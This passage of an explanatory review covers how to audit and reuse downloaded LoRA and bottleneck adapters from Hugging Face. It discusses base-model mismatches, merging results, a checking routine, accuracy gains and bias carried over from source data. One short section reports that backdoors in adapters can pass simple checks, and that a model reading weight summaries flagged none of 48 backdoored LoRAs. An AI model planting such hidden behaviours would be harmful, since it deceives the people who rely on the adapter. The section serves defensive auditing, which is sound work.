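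Aharon and colleagues measured the damage by merging the four accepted adapters into Llama 3.1 at full strength, then repeating the merge with the rejected ones included. They tested each merged model on GSM8K, whose test set has 1,319 school mathematics problems, and on HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems.

| Adapters merged | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.707 | 0.628 |
| The four accepted | 0.615 | 0.476 |
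| The four and the empty one | 0.612 | 0.476 |
| The four and the Llama 3 one | 0.381 | 0.409 |
| The four and both rejected ones | 0.367 | 0.427 |

With the empty adapter, the model solved about four fewer GSM8K problems, which is well within chance variation. With the Llama 3 adapter, it solved about 309 fewer. Aharon and colleagues also merged the set they would have used without an audit, which had the two rejected files in place of the accepted programming and medical adapters. This merge scored 0.491, so a study of merging would have reported a loss of about 22 points instead of 9.

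The experiment shows that this one adapter caused the damage, but not that the wrong base model was the reason. Aharon and colleagues never ran the adapter on its own base, Llama 3, where it might have ruined the model's arithmetic too. The adapter's weight change was nearly three times as large as that of the strongest accepted adapter, and its uploader had trained it to tell stories.

### How much harm a wrong base does

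Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates*, made the comparison missing from the audit. They trained LoRAs for mathematics, programming and commonsense questions on Qwen2-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and tested them on that model. They then applied the same files to the next version, Qwen2.5-7B, without further training. The last column shows results for LoRAs they trained on the new version from the start.

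| Test | LoRA on Qwen2 | Same LoRA on Qwen2.5 | New LoRA on Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 81.0 | 40.0 | 84.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 62.8 | 75.6 | 75.0 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 73.1 | 18.1 | 72.6 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 89.6 | 92.3 | 92.9 |

Using the wrong base model can therefore halve a score or do no harm, even when both models have the same shape. BoolQ is the closest of these tests to a two-category classifier. Random guessing would score about 50% on it, so at 18.1% the model was probably often failing to give a usable yes or no. Bottleneck adapters lost less accuracy than LoRA. Their average over eight commonsense tests fell from 86.9 to 76.8, while LoRA's fell from 84.1 to 69.1.

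Results for the two versions of Llama in the audit are more encouraging. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) fully fine-tuned Llama 3.0 8B Instruct on Turkish and added the resulting weight change to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Accuracy on a Turkish knowledge test rose from 27.7% to 43.2%, matching the fine-tuned Llama 3.0. With the same method, accuracy rose from 27.6% to 32.3% for Malagasy but fell slightly for Sinhala, from 33.0% to 32.3%. These weight changes came from full fine-tuning rather than LoRAs, but merging a LoRA also adds a weight change to the base model. Moving from Llama 3 to 3.1 evidently doesn't by itself make such an addition harmful, which makes it more likely that the storytelling adapter did harm for other reasons.

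Weight changes seem to transfer better between models that are more alike. Lin and colleagues also transferred them between snapshots of one model, OLMo 2 7B, from different stages of its pretraining. The last snapshot scored 65.5% on GSM8K without fine-tuning. Adding the weight change from fine-tuning the snapshot just before it raised the score to 77.1%, while adding the change from the earliest snapshot lowered it to 19.6%.

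Some mismatches are deliberate. *MiCA Learns More Knowledge Than LoRA and Full Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes adapters trained on the plain version of Llama 2 and then attached to the chat version, so that the model would still follow instructions. The base-model check would reject this combination, so an adapter that fails the check may still work, but the user has good reason to test it before going further.

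### Eighty adapters from a search

Aharon and colleagues could learn little about how common these problems are from six hand-picked files, so they drew a larger sample. They searched Hugging Face for LoRAs made for Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. After removing duplicates and the adapters they already knew, they shuffled the results and took 40 for each model.

| | Llama 3.1 | Mistral v0.3 | Both |
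|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Loaded | 35 | 27 | 62 |
| Named another base model | 15 | 26 | 41 |
| Norm below the threshold | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Passed both checks | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Only 7.5% of the adapters passed, but most of the 41 that named another base may work perfectly well on that base. A search for "mistral 7b" mainly finds adapters for versions 0.1 and 0.2, which are useless only to someone who has chosen 0.3. The 92.5% failure rate therefore estimates how often someone who picks from search results without reading the configuration file would get an unsuitable adapter. It doesn't estimate the rate for the whole hub, because the sample came only from search results.

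Comparing names exactly may have added false alarms. Aharon and colleagues compared each adapter's declared base with the name of NousResearch's uploaded copy of Llama 3.1. Taken literally, this check would reject an adapter whose configuration names Meta's own upload of the same weights. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, accepted LoRAs trained on compressed copies of the model when they assembled their pool of 958.

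The 11 adapters with low norms are not necessarily empty either. The accepted adapter for general language tasks has a norm of 1.07, and it lowered the GSM8K score from 0.707 to 0.654 when Aharon and colleagues attached it alone. An adapter with a norm of 0.9 could easily have an effect of similar size, and the audit would still count it as near zero.

Some of the 18 files that didn't load may still work. Kliukovkin listed 8,530 repositories that their owners had tagged as adapters for seven well-known models. Of these, 1,246 had no configuration file in the main folder, and another 207 were open only to users with permission. Software can also cause failures. *Bolo* (2026) found that many widely downloaded Hugging Face models failed to run with the official example code, often because a required program was missing. Four adapters in the Llama half of the sample loaded but appear in none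 of the last three rows of the table, and the paper doesn't explain why.

Aharon and colleagues repeated the check with 40 adapters each for two smaller Llama models and Qwen2.5-7B. Twelve of the 120 passed, and the main reason for failure was again that the adapter's declared base model was different.

### Why a quick test missed the Llama 3 adapter

A user might prefer to skip the paperwork and see whether the adapted model behaves sensibly. Aharon and colleagues tried this with ten short prompts. They ran each one with and without the adapter and compared the probabilities that the model gave to every possible next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

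$$\sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the two probabilities for token $i$. It is zero if the adapter changes nothing. Moving a choice between two tokens from 50–50 to 72–28 gives a divergence of about 0.10.

| Adapter | Divergence | Same top token |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.42 | 60% |
| Programming | 0.04 | 80% |
| General language tasks | 0.01 | 70% |
| Medicine | 0.06 | 60% |
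| Empty | 0.00 | 100% |
| Llama 3 | 0.10 | 80% |

The test clearly identified the empty adapter. But the Llama 3 adapter, at 0.10, fell within the range of the accepted adapters and changed the output much less than the mathematics adapter did. Aharon and colleagues attribute this to the two Llama versions sharing a design and most of their training, so the adapted model still produces coherent text. With short prompts, small errors also have no time to build up. If an adapter spoils one reasoning step in 50, a 20-step solution is error-free only about two-thirds of the time, since $0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$.

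The problem was immediately visible in the configuration file, which correctly listed Llama 3. If the uploader had written "Llama 3.1" there, the adapter would have passed both checks and the ten prompts. Liu and colleagues' filters, which removed LoRAs with the wrong matrix shapes or invalid numbers, would also have missed the error, because Llama 3 and 3.1 have matrices of the same size.

Users can check which base model a merged model came from by comparing the weights. In the Hugging Face discussion *Weight diff visualization*, the user yumemio asked for such a comparison on a new upload of Reflection, a language model with 70 billion weights, because an earlier upload had apparently come from Llama 3 instead of 3.1. Another user plotted how the first ten layers differed from those of both versions and concluded that the new upload came from Llama 3.1, as its card stated. *modelDNA* (2026)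 automates this kind of comparison by sampling the weights. A separate LoRA file contains no base weights, so users can't check its origin by subtracting a candidate base model's weights from it.

### Faults that pass both checks

Neither check reveals anything about the source dataset. An adapter trained on film reviews and one trained on customer complaints can have the same base, rank and norm. So can two sentiment adapters, even if only one has learned to rate a dialect as negative.

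Backdoors, or planted behaviours, can also go unnoticed. Aharon and colleagues acknowledge that an adapter with a large norm and the right base may still contain one. Even a much more detailed look at the weights can fail. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model that read a one-page summary of each weight change flagged none of 48 LoRAs with backdoors. It flagged 41 when it could compare outputs instead. The test covered only one form of summary and two LoRA designs.

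### Checking a file before using it

The firm with the film-review adapter can turn the audit into a routine. Most of it, apart from labelling the complaints, takes less than an hour.

1. Open the configuration file and compare its base model, including the version, with the one the classifier will load. BERT-base comes in a version that distinguishes capital letters and one that doesn't, and an adapter for either will load into both. If the names differ, find out whether they refer to the same weights. If they don't, switch to the declared base or treat the adapter as untested.

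2. Look at the size of the weight file and search it for invalid or extremely large numbers. A rank-16 LoRA needs about half a megabyte for each 4096 by 4096 matrix at the usual four bytes per number, so a file of a few hundred bytes is empty.

3. For a LoRA, compute the total norm with the scaling that the configuration specifies. The storytelling adapter's card gives a rank of 64, a constant of 32 and an option that divides by the square root of the rank. Its scaling factor is therefore 32/8 = 4. Someone who overlooked the option would use 32/64 = 0.5 and get a norm eight times too small. For a small model such as BERT, compare the result with other adapters for the same model, since Aharon and colleagues chose their threshold for a much larger one. A bottleneck adapter has no such norm, so go straight to loading it.

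4. Load the adapter with the right command and check where it went. Hugging Face's *Troubleshooting* warns that people often use `get_peft_model()`, which sets up a new adapter for training, when they need `PeftModel.from_pretrained()`. The mistake would leave the firm testing an untrained adapter. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), which trained classifiers to detect unsafe prompts, notes that the adapter library raises an error only if none of the layer names in the configuration match the model. If some match, the adapter may attach to part of the model without any complaint. The command `get_layer_status()` lists the layers that actually have it.

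5. Run a few dozen complaints with the adapter switched on and off, keeping the same head. Identical scores mean that the adapter is empty or inactive. Different scores mean only that it does something.

6. Test the adapter alone on labelled complaints before merging it with anything. Train one head with the adapter and another without it, on the same examples, and compare them on complaints that neither has seen. A relevant name is no guarantee of improvement. The mathematics adapter in the audit passed both checks, yet on its own it lowered Llama's GSM8K score from 0.707 to 0.660. A different mathematics adapter raised Mistral's from 0.498 to 0.527. With 500 test complaints and an accuracy of about 90%, each score has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so a gap of one point means little.

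7. If the firm still wants to merge several adapters, add them one at a time and repeat the test after each. In Aharon and colleagues' merge of the four accepted adapters, the GSM8K score fell from 0.707 to 0.685 after the programming adapter, then to 0.651, 0.629 and 0.615. Testing only the final model would have shown the whole loss but not which additions caused it. Keep the separate files too, because the firm will need them if it later has to remove one.

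## Experiments on accuracy: what a stranger's adapter adds to a new task

An adapter can fit its base model and change the output without helping with the user's task. Experiments clearly show that an adapter's source dataset affects the accuracy of the finished classifier. In most cases, though, a downloaded adapter does not beat one that the user trains on the same labelled data. This matters to the firm with the customer complaints, which could use its labelled complaints to train its own adapter instead of building on a downloaded one.

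### Forty-two sources and eleven target tasks

Poth, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2021), in *What to Pre-Train on?*, tested the first question with bottleneck adapters for BERT-base and RoBERTa-base. They trained one adapter on each of 42 source datasets, then trained each one further on 11 target tasks, using at most 1,000 examples per task. For comparison, they trained a fresh adapter on the same examples.

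With RoBERTa, starting from a source adapter raised the score in 243 of the 462 pairings (53%) and lowered it in 203 (44%). The worst pairings lost about 60% of the score. Only five of the 11 target tasks gained on average, so for the other six, starting from scratch would have been better than picking a source at random.

Two of the target tasks show how much accuracy depends on the source. One is labelling film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes as positive or negative. The other is RTE, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

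| Source dataset | Rotten Tomatoes | RTE |
|---|---|---|
| None (fresh adapter) | 88.4 | 65.6 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 92.0 | 69.8 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 88.3 | 83.5 |
| SNLI (the same question, other sentences) | 82.8 | 76.4 |
| CoNLL 2003 (parts of speech) | 71.2 | 53.1 |

MNLI and SNLI are datasets for the same sentence-pair task, yet the MNLI adapter left the film-review score unchanged and the SNLI adapter lowered it by almost six points. The SNLI adapter also severely lowered scores on several other tasks, so it may simply have trained badly. Either way, users could not have predicted the drop from a card that listed only "sentence-pair classification".

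The SST-2 adapter, the kind the engineer found on the hub, raised the score on five of the 11 tasks and lowered it on six. Its best classification result, on Rotten Tomatoes, probably overstates how well it transfers. SST's sentences come from the same collection of reviews, so the adapter's training data probably included some of the test sentences.

Adapters transferred better between tasks of the same type, such as from one classification task to another. When the types differed, eight of the 11 target tasks lost accuracy on average.

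### Predicting the best source

Since nearly half the pairings did harm, Poth and colleagues looked for a way to pick a good source without trying them all. They scored each method by its regret, which is how far the best of its top $k$ picks falls short of the best source available:

$$\text{regret}_k = \frac{\text{best score of all} - \text{best score among the } k \text{ picks}}{\text{best score of all}}$$

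The best source for Rotten Tomatoes was SST-2, at 92.0. If the best of a method's three picks was Yelp reviews, at 89.3, its regret would be about 3%.

Comparing the datasets' text gave the best results for the effort. A sentence-encoding model turned each dataset into a vector, and the researchers ranked the sources by how closely their vectors matched the target's. When they picked the top three sources, the average regret was 1.6% for RoBERTa and 0.6% for BERT, compared with more than 7% for random picks. Choosing the largest datasets did worse than choosing at random.

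This method needs the source dataset, or at least a vector computed from it. Someone who has only the adapters can train each one briefly on the target task and see which does best. For classification tasks, this brief training was just as reliable, and with RoBERTa the top three always included the best source. But it took about 125 times as much computing as comparing text, and the amount grows with every adapter in the collection.

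All 42 adapters came from one laboratory, which trained them in the same way and knew exactly what data it had used. Adapters on a hub come from many sources, are trained in different ways and lack a complete record of their training data.

### 958 adapters from strangers

Most research on reusing LoRAs tested only LoRAs that the researchers had trained themselves. *LoraHub* (2023), which helped to establish adaptive merging, was no exception. In adaptive merging, a user combines several LoRAs and uses a few examples of the new task to decide how much weight to give each one. Liu and colleagues tried the method on LoRAs that people had uploaded to Hugging Face for their own purposes.

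The researchers chose Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct because it had the most public LoRAs at the time. They kept LoRAs for text generation with weights in safetensors, a file format that can't run code when opened. They dropped LoRAs that had faulty weights, unusual settings (such as a different rank in each layer) or no stated licence. This left 958. Half of the uploaders contributed only one LoRA, and the most prolific contributed 99.

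The 62 target tasks ranged from school mathematics and science questions to sorting sections of research papers. One was to decide whether a tweet contains a customer complaint. The scores are averages over classification, multiple-choice and open-ended questions, and the model always wrote its answer as text instead of using a classification head. For each task, the researchers used only 100 labelled examples, 80 for training and 20 for checking progress.

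Their own merging method first tested all 958 LoRAs on the target examples and kept the best 30. It then multiplied each LoRA's change to each matrix by a separate coefficient and added the results to the base model. If each LoRA alters seven matrices in each of Llama's 32 layers, that makes 6,720 coefficients. The researchers left the LoRAs unchanged and trained only the coefficients, starting from zero and running 100 steps of gradient descent on the 80 training examples. They kept the version that did best on the other 20.

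Anyone with 100 labelled examples can also use them to train a new LoRA. Earlier studies had often left out this comparison. Llama alone scored 0.467 on average, and the new LoRA scored 0.657. The merges did as follows, with and without the new LoRA as one of the ingredients:

| LoRAs in the merge | Without the new LoRA | With the new LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| 30 random downloads, equal weights | 0.496 | 0.536 |
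| 30 random downloads, *LoraHub*'s method | 0.563 | 0.663 |
| Best 30 downloads, Liu and colleagues' method | 0.652 | 0.675 |
| 30 LoRAs with random weights, same method | not reported | 0.672 |

Mixtures of downloaded LoRAs with tuned coefficients clearly outperformed Llama alone. But even the best 30 of the 958 did slightly worse than a new LoRA trained directly on the same 100 examples, unless that new LoRA was added to the mixture. π-Tuning reached 0.668 without it in the mixture, but the method trains a new LoRA as part of its procedure.

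The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,956 LoRAs for Qwen3-4B, a smaller model from Alibaba, and got similar results. A new LoRA scored 0.668, the best merge without it scored 0.657, and the best merge with it scored 0.681.

### Random weights do almost as well

Merging the downloaded LoRAs with the new LoRA scored about two points higher than using the new LoRA alone. To test whether the gain came from useful knowledge in the downloads, Liu and colleagues replaced every number in the downloaded LoRAs with a random one, keeping only the numbers' typical size, and merged them in the same way. The merge scored 0.672 with the random LoRAs and 0.675 with the real ones.

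The researchers suspect that merging acts as regularisation, which stops a model from fitting a small training set too closely. The evidence for this is incomplete. When they trained the new LoRA with standard forms of regularisation, such as randomly switching off parts of it during training, the best score was 0.659. Tuning thousands of coefficients helps more than that, but they don't fully explain why.

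The firm could get nearly all of this gain by merging its own adapter with random numbers that it generated itself. These would not bring in a stranger's film reviews, any bias learned from them or any planted behaviour.

Some of the real downloaded LoRAs were useful. When the new LoRA was not in the mixture, choosing the LoRAs that had scored best on the target task worked better than choosing at random. Tested one at a time, several of the downloaded LoRAs improved on Llama by more than 5% on some tasks, though few did meaningfully better than the new LoRA.

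Downloaded adapters may be more useful when labelled examples are very scarce. With only ten examples per task, a new LoRA scored 0.546, the best merge that left it out scored 0.578, and real LoRAs did better than random ones. But the paper's table also lists 0.578 as the base model's score in this test. That is the score for Qwen3 in the other rerun, not the 0.467 reported for Llama, so it is hard to tell whether merging beat using no adapter.

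### A smaller pool of relevant adapters

If strangers' LoRAs add so little, it is unclear why earlier work succeeded. Liu and colleagues replaced the 958 downloads with the LoRAs they had trained for the 62 target tasks. For each task, they merged its own LoRA with the best-scoring ones from the other tasks. Many of those LoRAs came from closely related tasks. For example, six of the tasks used the same sentence-pair test in different languages.

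This pool was about one-fifteenth the size of the other, but merges from it consistently scored higher. The researchers then removed the most helpful LoRAs for each task, first 5, then 10, 15 and 20, and merged the next 10. Accuracy fell each time, until the merge did about as well as one with random weights.

The second step matters because a shared rank and training method might be enough to make LoRAs from one laboratory work well together. The LoRAs left after the removals still shared both but were not similar to the target task, and they no longer helped.

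*JIVEAdapter* (2026), which also used adapters trained for the experiment, found a similar pattern. Its method separates what a group of adapters shares from what is specific to each task. For a new task, it can borrow the specific part from the most similar adapter and adjust only its strength, or train that part on the new task. When the tasks were different genres of MNLI, borrowing scored 89.33 and training 89.36. On a mixed set of language-understanding tasks, borrowing scored 70.62 and training 81.82.

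### The argument for a pause

Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Pause Recycling LoRAs and Prioritize Mechanisms to Uncover Limits and Effectiveness* that researchers should stop inventing ways to combine LoRAs until they know when combining them works. They were mainly concerned with users who have no data for the new task.

Their theoretical argument uses a transformer with a single layer. Suppose one LoRA teaches it that Ann's spouse is Bob, and another that Bob lives in London. Can the model with both LoRAs say where Ann's spouse lives? Each prompt produces a vector of internal values, $\phi$. The smallest LoRA that changes the answer to that prompt from "old" to "new" is

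$$\Delta W = \frac{(\text{new} - \text{old})\,\phi^\top}{\lVert \phi \rVert^2}$$

where "new" and "old" stand for the vectors of the two answers. On another prompt, with internal values $\psi$, the same LoRA changes the output by

$$\Delta W \psi = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\lVert \phi \rVert^2}\,(\text{new} - \text{old})$$

The effect therefore depends only on how much the two prompts overlap. The question about where Ann's spouse lives overlaps somewhat with both training prompts, so the model gets a push towards both "Bob" and "London". It never identifies Bob as the spouse and then looks up where he lives. A question about where Carol's spouse lives would get about the same push towards "London".

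Larger models have many layers and can reason in steps, so Chen and colleagues tested six, with 3 billion to 70 billion weights. They paired real names with false facts, which the models could not already know. With one LoRA for spouses and another for homes, the models correctly answered between 1% and 9% of the questions that required both facts, even when prompted to reason step by step. The researchers then added examples about invented people to both LoRAs' training data, including worked solutions that joined the two facts. Accuracy rose to between 74% and 95%, but it stayed below 12% when the examples left out the worked steps.

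They also trained LoRAs on easier versions of a set of school mathematics problems and tested the combination on a harder version. Averaging the LoRAs raised accuracy from 5% to 10% for a general model with 1.5 billion weights, but cut it from 68% to 34% for a 7-billion-weight model that specialised in mathematics. One possible reason for the drop is that the LoRAs' training solutions were in ordinary prose, whereas the specialised model had learned to solve problems by writing code.

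From this, Chen and colleagues conclude that combining LoRAs is ineffective for new tasks unless the LoRAs' training data already includes such tasks. But accuracy was still between 43% and 92% when the worked examples joined other pairs of facts, such as whose child someone is and where the parent lives. The training data apparently had to include the pattern of reasoning, but not the exact question.

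The argument fits well with Liu and colleagues' results for merging without target examples. An equal-weight average of 30 downloaded adapters scored 0.496, and Arrow, which selects LoRAs using only their weights, scored 0.471. Both scores are close to Llama's 0.467. Arrow was also one of the two methods in the two-fact experiment. The argument fits less well when a user has labelled examples, since tuning the coefficients on 100 of them raised the merged adapters' score to 0.652.

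The theorem also barely applies to most classifiers. Deciding whether a tweet is a complaint doesn't require finding a fact in one adapter and then a related fact in another. The case for a pause is therefore strong for text generation that combines knowledge from separate adapters, but weaker for most classification.

### Results in favour of reuse

In *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations*, Dhasade, Kermarrec and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for reusing strangers' adapters. They collected 1,567 LoRAs for Llama 2 7B from Hugging Face, without any information about their training data. They used routing, which chooses adapters separately for each input, instead of making one merged model.

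For each of 48 known tasks, they first took up to 200 labelled examples and looked for the LoRA that did best on them. To save time, they tested the LoRAs in rounds and dropped the weakest after each. When a new input arrives, the system finds the three tasks whose examples it most resembles and combines their LoRAs, giving more weight to the closer matches.

On average, the strangers' LoRAs achieved 89.6% of the score of a LoRA trained specifically for the task. When the system had no labelled examples of the task and had to rely on its resemblance to others, the figure was 85.7%. The averages hide a large difference between classification and text generation:

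| Task | LoRA trained for the task | Strangers' LoRAs, with examples | Strangers' LoRAs, without examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 90.0 | 89.0 | 88.5 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 73.1 | 69.6 | 70.3 |
| Do two sentences mean the same? | 63.5 | 38.5 | 52.5 |
| Turning data into sentences | 63.5 | 48.7 | 36.2 |
| Translation | 13.1 | 11.5 | 5.2 |

The first three rows give the percentage of correct answers, and the last two measure how many words or phrases the output shares with a reference text. Sentiment accuracy fell only from 90.0 to 88.5, a difference of three items on a 200-item test. Without examples of the task, the scores for both kinds of text generation fell by around half. Classification sometimes suffered too, as the third row shows.

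These results don't contradict those of Liu and colleagues, because Dhasade and colleagues compared their system with other routing methods and with specially trained LoRAs, not with a new LoRA trained on the 200 examples. They also couldn't be sure that the tasks were new to the strangers' LoRAs. They left out the 48 LoRAs they knew had been trained on these tasks, but sentiment datasets are popular, and some uploaders may well have used the same ones.

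D Souza, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAWeaver*, avoided that uncertainty by using the 48 documented LoRAs and withholding the one for the task under test. The pattern was similar. With Llama 2 7B, sentiment accuracy was 88.5%, compared with 90.0% for the withheld LoRA, but the score for turning data into sentences was 41.0, compared with 63.4 for the withheld LoRA.

They also tried tasks outside the collection and compared the results with Llama 2 alone. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the score rose from 30.2% to 47.9%. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test that requires written solutions, it rose from 0% to 3.9%. The score of zero suggests that Llama 2 alone was not giving its answers in the required format. Some of the improvement on both tests may therefore come from learning the answer format, which almost any adapter trained on questions and answers could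 teach.

### Finding a relevant adapter

Popularity is a poor guide to which files are worth trying. Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026), in *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, tested more than 2,000 fine-tuned models from Hugging Face, only some of them adapters. For every base model studied, they found rarely downloaded versions that beat the popular ones. The best version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 96.0% on GSM8K, compared with 83.2% for the best popular version. Over 90% of these overlooked models had no documentation of their performance on the tasks they were good at.

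Some of the smaller gains may be luck. The best of hundreds of versions of Qwen2.5-7B beat the popular ones by 0.8 points on the full set of 2,500 questions, which is about one standard error. A gain of 12.8 points is too large to be luck, but a model trained on the test questions could also score 96%. Users can't rule this out unless they know what data the uploader used.

Kahana and colleagues found that about 50 questions per model were enough to find one of the top three models, if the search dropped most candidates early. For a pool of 958 adapters, that would still take almost 48,000 questions for each new task. Liu and colleagues used 100 examples per LoRA, or 95,800 runs of the model. The user also needs labelled examples to test with, and could use them to train a new adapter instead.

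Poth and colleagues found that comparing datasets takes far less computation, but it works only if the user knows what each adapter was trained on. The selection method of D Souza and colleagues also requires this knowledge, because it needs 20 examples from every adapter's training data. On a hub where most pages name no dataset, users can apply either method to only a fraction of the adapters.

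None of these experiments ranked strangers' adapters by their verified source datasets, so we don't know how much better disclosure would have improved the results. It might not have helped with the 958 LoRAs if none of them was close enough to the target tasks. The uploaders had recorded so little that Liu and colleagues could not tell whether they had missed the useful LoRAs or whether differences in training had made the LoRAs incompatible. The researchers called for hubs to adopt standard metadata and record how each LoRA was trained.

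## Experiments on bias: what a classifier inherits from the data behind its adapter

An adapter can raise a classifier's overall accuracy and still make it treat some people worse than others. A classifier is biased if its decisions vary with something that should not affect them, such as a country name or a dialect. Experiments since 2020 show that bias can pass from one stage of training to the next. Whether it survives depends largely on how many weights the later stage can change and what the later data contains. Most of this research concerns whole models, so applying it to a downloaded adapter takes some care.

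### From film reviews to flagged messages

Training strengthens any pattern in the source dataset that helps to predict the labels, whether or not it makes sense elsewhere. If reviewers mostly disliked films set in a certain country, adapter training will tend to move the vectors for texts that name the country towards those for negative reviews. If a user replaces the uploader's head with a new one, the new head still receives the shifted vectors.

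The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the firm with the film-review adapter wants to flag abusive messages so that staff need not answer them. A false positive would leave a polite customer without a reply. Half the reviews in the source dataset are negative, including 80 of the 100 that name country A and 50 of the 100 that name country B. The name of country A is therefore four times as common in negative reviews as in positive ones. If a typical harsh word, such as "dreadful", is also four times as common in negative reviews, the word and the country's name are equally good evidence of a bad review. Suppose the adapter has learned to give one point for each harsh word, one point for the name of country A and none for the name of country B.

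For each of the two countries, the firm receives 100 polite messages that mention it. In each group, 40 messages contain no harsh words, 30 contain one, 20 contain two and 10 contain three. The uploader's head labels a text negative if it scores at least two points. The firm replaces it with a new head trained on 300 of its own messages. Because abusive messages contain more harsh words than bad reviews do, the new head's limit is three points.

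| Head | False positives, country B | False positives, country A |
|---|---|---|
| Uploader's (two points) | 30% | 60% |
| New (three points) | 10% | 30% |

The new head makes fewer mistakes in both groups, and the gap between them narrows from 30 percentage points to 20. But a polite customer who mentions country A is now three times as likely to go unanswered as one who mentions country B, up from twice as likely.

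If the adapter's vectors also record the country name separately, the head could learn to subtract the extra point, but it has few examples to learn this from. Suppose five of the 300 training messages are polite and name country A. Lowering their false-positive rate from 30% to 10% would correct one message on average, which would barely change the head's training score.

The firm could train the adapter further instead of freezing it. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, use a linear classifier to explain why a bias can survive this too. Each step of training changes the classifier's weights $w$ by a multiple of

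$$(\sigma(w^\top x_i) - y_i)\, x_i$$

where $x_i$ is a training example, $y_i$ is its label and $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability. Every change therefore points along some training example. If $v$ is the direction that represents country A and no example has any component along $v$, then $w^\top v$ stays exactly as it was. A transformer isn't linear, and its vectors for different words overlap, so the effect of the name may drift. But without examples that name the country, training has no direct way to correct it.

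### Measuring bias with swapped names and error rates

One way to detect such a bias is to change only the identity term in a text and compare the two outputs. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) does this with 500 pairs of mortgage applications under Black and White names. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) adds demographic and social details to descriptions of emergency patients and checks whether the predicted urgency changes. A version of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned for the task kept its original prediction in about 96% of cases on external test descriptions, while several models without that training changed their predictions more often. Evidently, fine-tuning on relevant data can make a model's predictions more stable, though it can also make them more biased.

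Another way is to compare error rates between groups. The false-positive rate for group $g$ in the invented example is

$$\text{FPR}_g = \frac{\text{polite messages from } g \text{ that the classifier flags}}{\text{all polite messages from } g}$$

The true-positive rate is the share of abusive messages that the classifier correctly flags. Researchers often report the equalised odds difference, which is usually the larger of the gaps between groups in false-positive rate and in true-positive rate. They also report the demographic parity difference, the gap in how often the classifier flags each group's messages, rightly or wrongly. These measures can disagree. Gomezjurado Gonzalez, Naganuma and colleagues (2025), in *On Fairness of Task Arithmetic*, cite a proof that if one group sends more abusive messages, a classifier cannot in general have equal flagging rates, equal error rates and probabilities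 that mean the same thing for every group. The firm has to decide which kind of error matters most, and here it is probably false positives, since they leave polite customers without an answer.

Measuring a gap in error rates between groups takes many labelled examples. With 50 polite messages per group and true error rates of 30% and 10%, the measured gap has a standard error of about 8 points. Swapping names takes fewer examples, because each message is compared with an altered copy of itself, and it requires no labels. But it only detects bias related to cues that someone thinks to swap. A dialect affects spelling, grammar and word choice throughout a message, so it is much harder to swap than a country name.

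### The country names on a model card

A popular sentiment classifier has a documented bias of this kind. DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT, and Hugging Face offers a copy trained on SST-2, the same film-review sentences as the engineer's adapter. This copy is a fully fine-tuned model, not an adapter. Its card, Hugging Face's *DistilBERT base uncased finetuned SST-2*, reports 91.3% accuracy and describes a risk of biased predictions. For the sentence "This film was filmed in France", the model puts the probability of a positive label at 0.89. Replacing "France" with "Afghanistan" lowers the probability to 0.08, which cuts the odds of a positive label by a factor of about 93.

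*Annals of AI bias* (2023), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, reported over 3.7 million downloads of this model in a single month. In further tests from the post and its comments, the model rated a suggestion to eat Indian food as 86% likely to be positive, but called similar suggestions about Polish and Cantonese food negative with over 98% confidence. It also rated wanting to buy a car as negative and having bought one as positive. None of these sentences describes anything as good or bad. Because SST-2 has no neutral label, weak associations can decide the answer, and the same could happen with the firm's more factual complaints.

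The association with Afghanistan could come from the film reviews in SST-2, from the text used to pretrain DistilBERT, or from both. Commenters on the blog blamed the people who had labelled a collection of tweets, although the card names SST-2. To find out, someone would have to train DistilBERT on SST-2 with and without the sentences that name countries. The card does not report such a test.

### Two experiments that seem to disagree

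In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested whether biases in a base model lead to biases in the classifiers built on it. They kept the fine-tuning data fixed and altered the base model, RoBERTa. They added random noise to its word vectors in some versions, reduced its gender associations with a method called SentDebias in others, and used random weights instead of pretrained ones in another. They fully fine-tuned every version to recognise people's occupations from online biographies, and most versions to recognise toxic comments from Wikipedia discussion pages.

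The classifiers' biases hardly changed. Although the researchers had removed the pronouns from the biographies, even after SentDebias the classifier was 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had originally used "he" as one whose had used "she". The fine-tuning data explained far more of the differences. When the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was 10% higher, the ratio of women's to men's true-positive rates was 6.5% higher. The reduction in bias that SentDebias achieved for nurses corresponded to a change of only 0.5% in that ratio.

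Salman and colleagues instead kept the data for the new task fixed and altered the source dataset, using image classifiers. In one experiment they added a small yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, a standard image collection, and trained a network on the altered collection. They then adapted the network to several other tasks whose training pictures contained no squares. Adding the square to a test picture still caused mistakes, more so when they had trained only a new last layer than when they had retrained the whole network. The bias carried over even when few source pictures had the square, and adding it to more of them did not consistently strengthen the bias in the new classifier.

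They next put the square on randomly chosen training pictures for the new task, so that it no longer predicted anything. Retraining the whole network on these pictures removed the bias, but training only a new last layer did not fully remove it.

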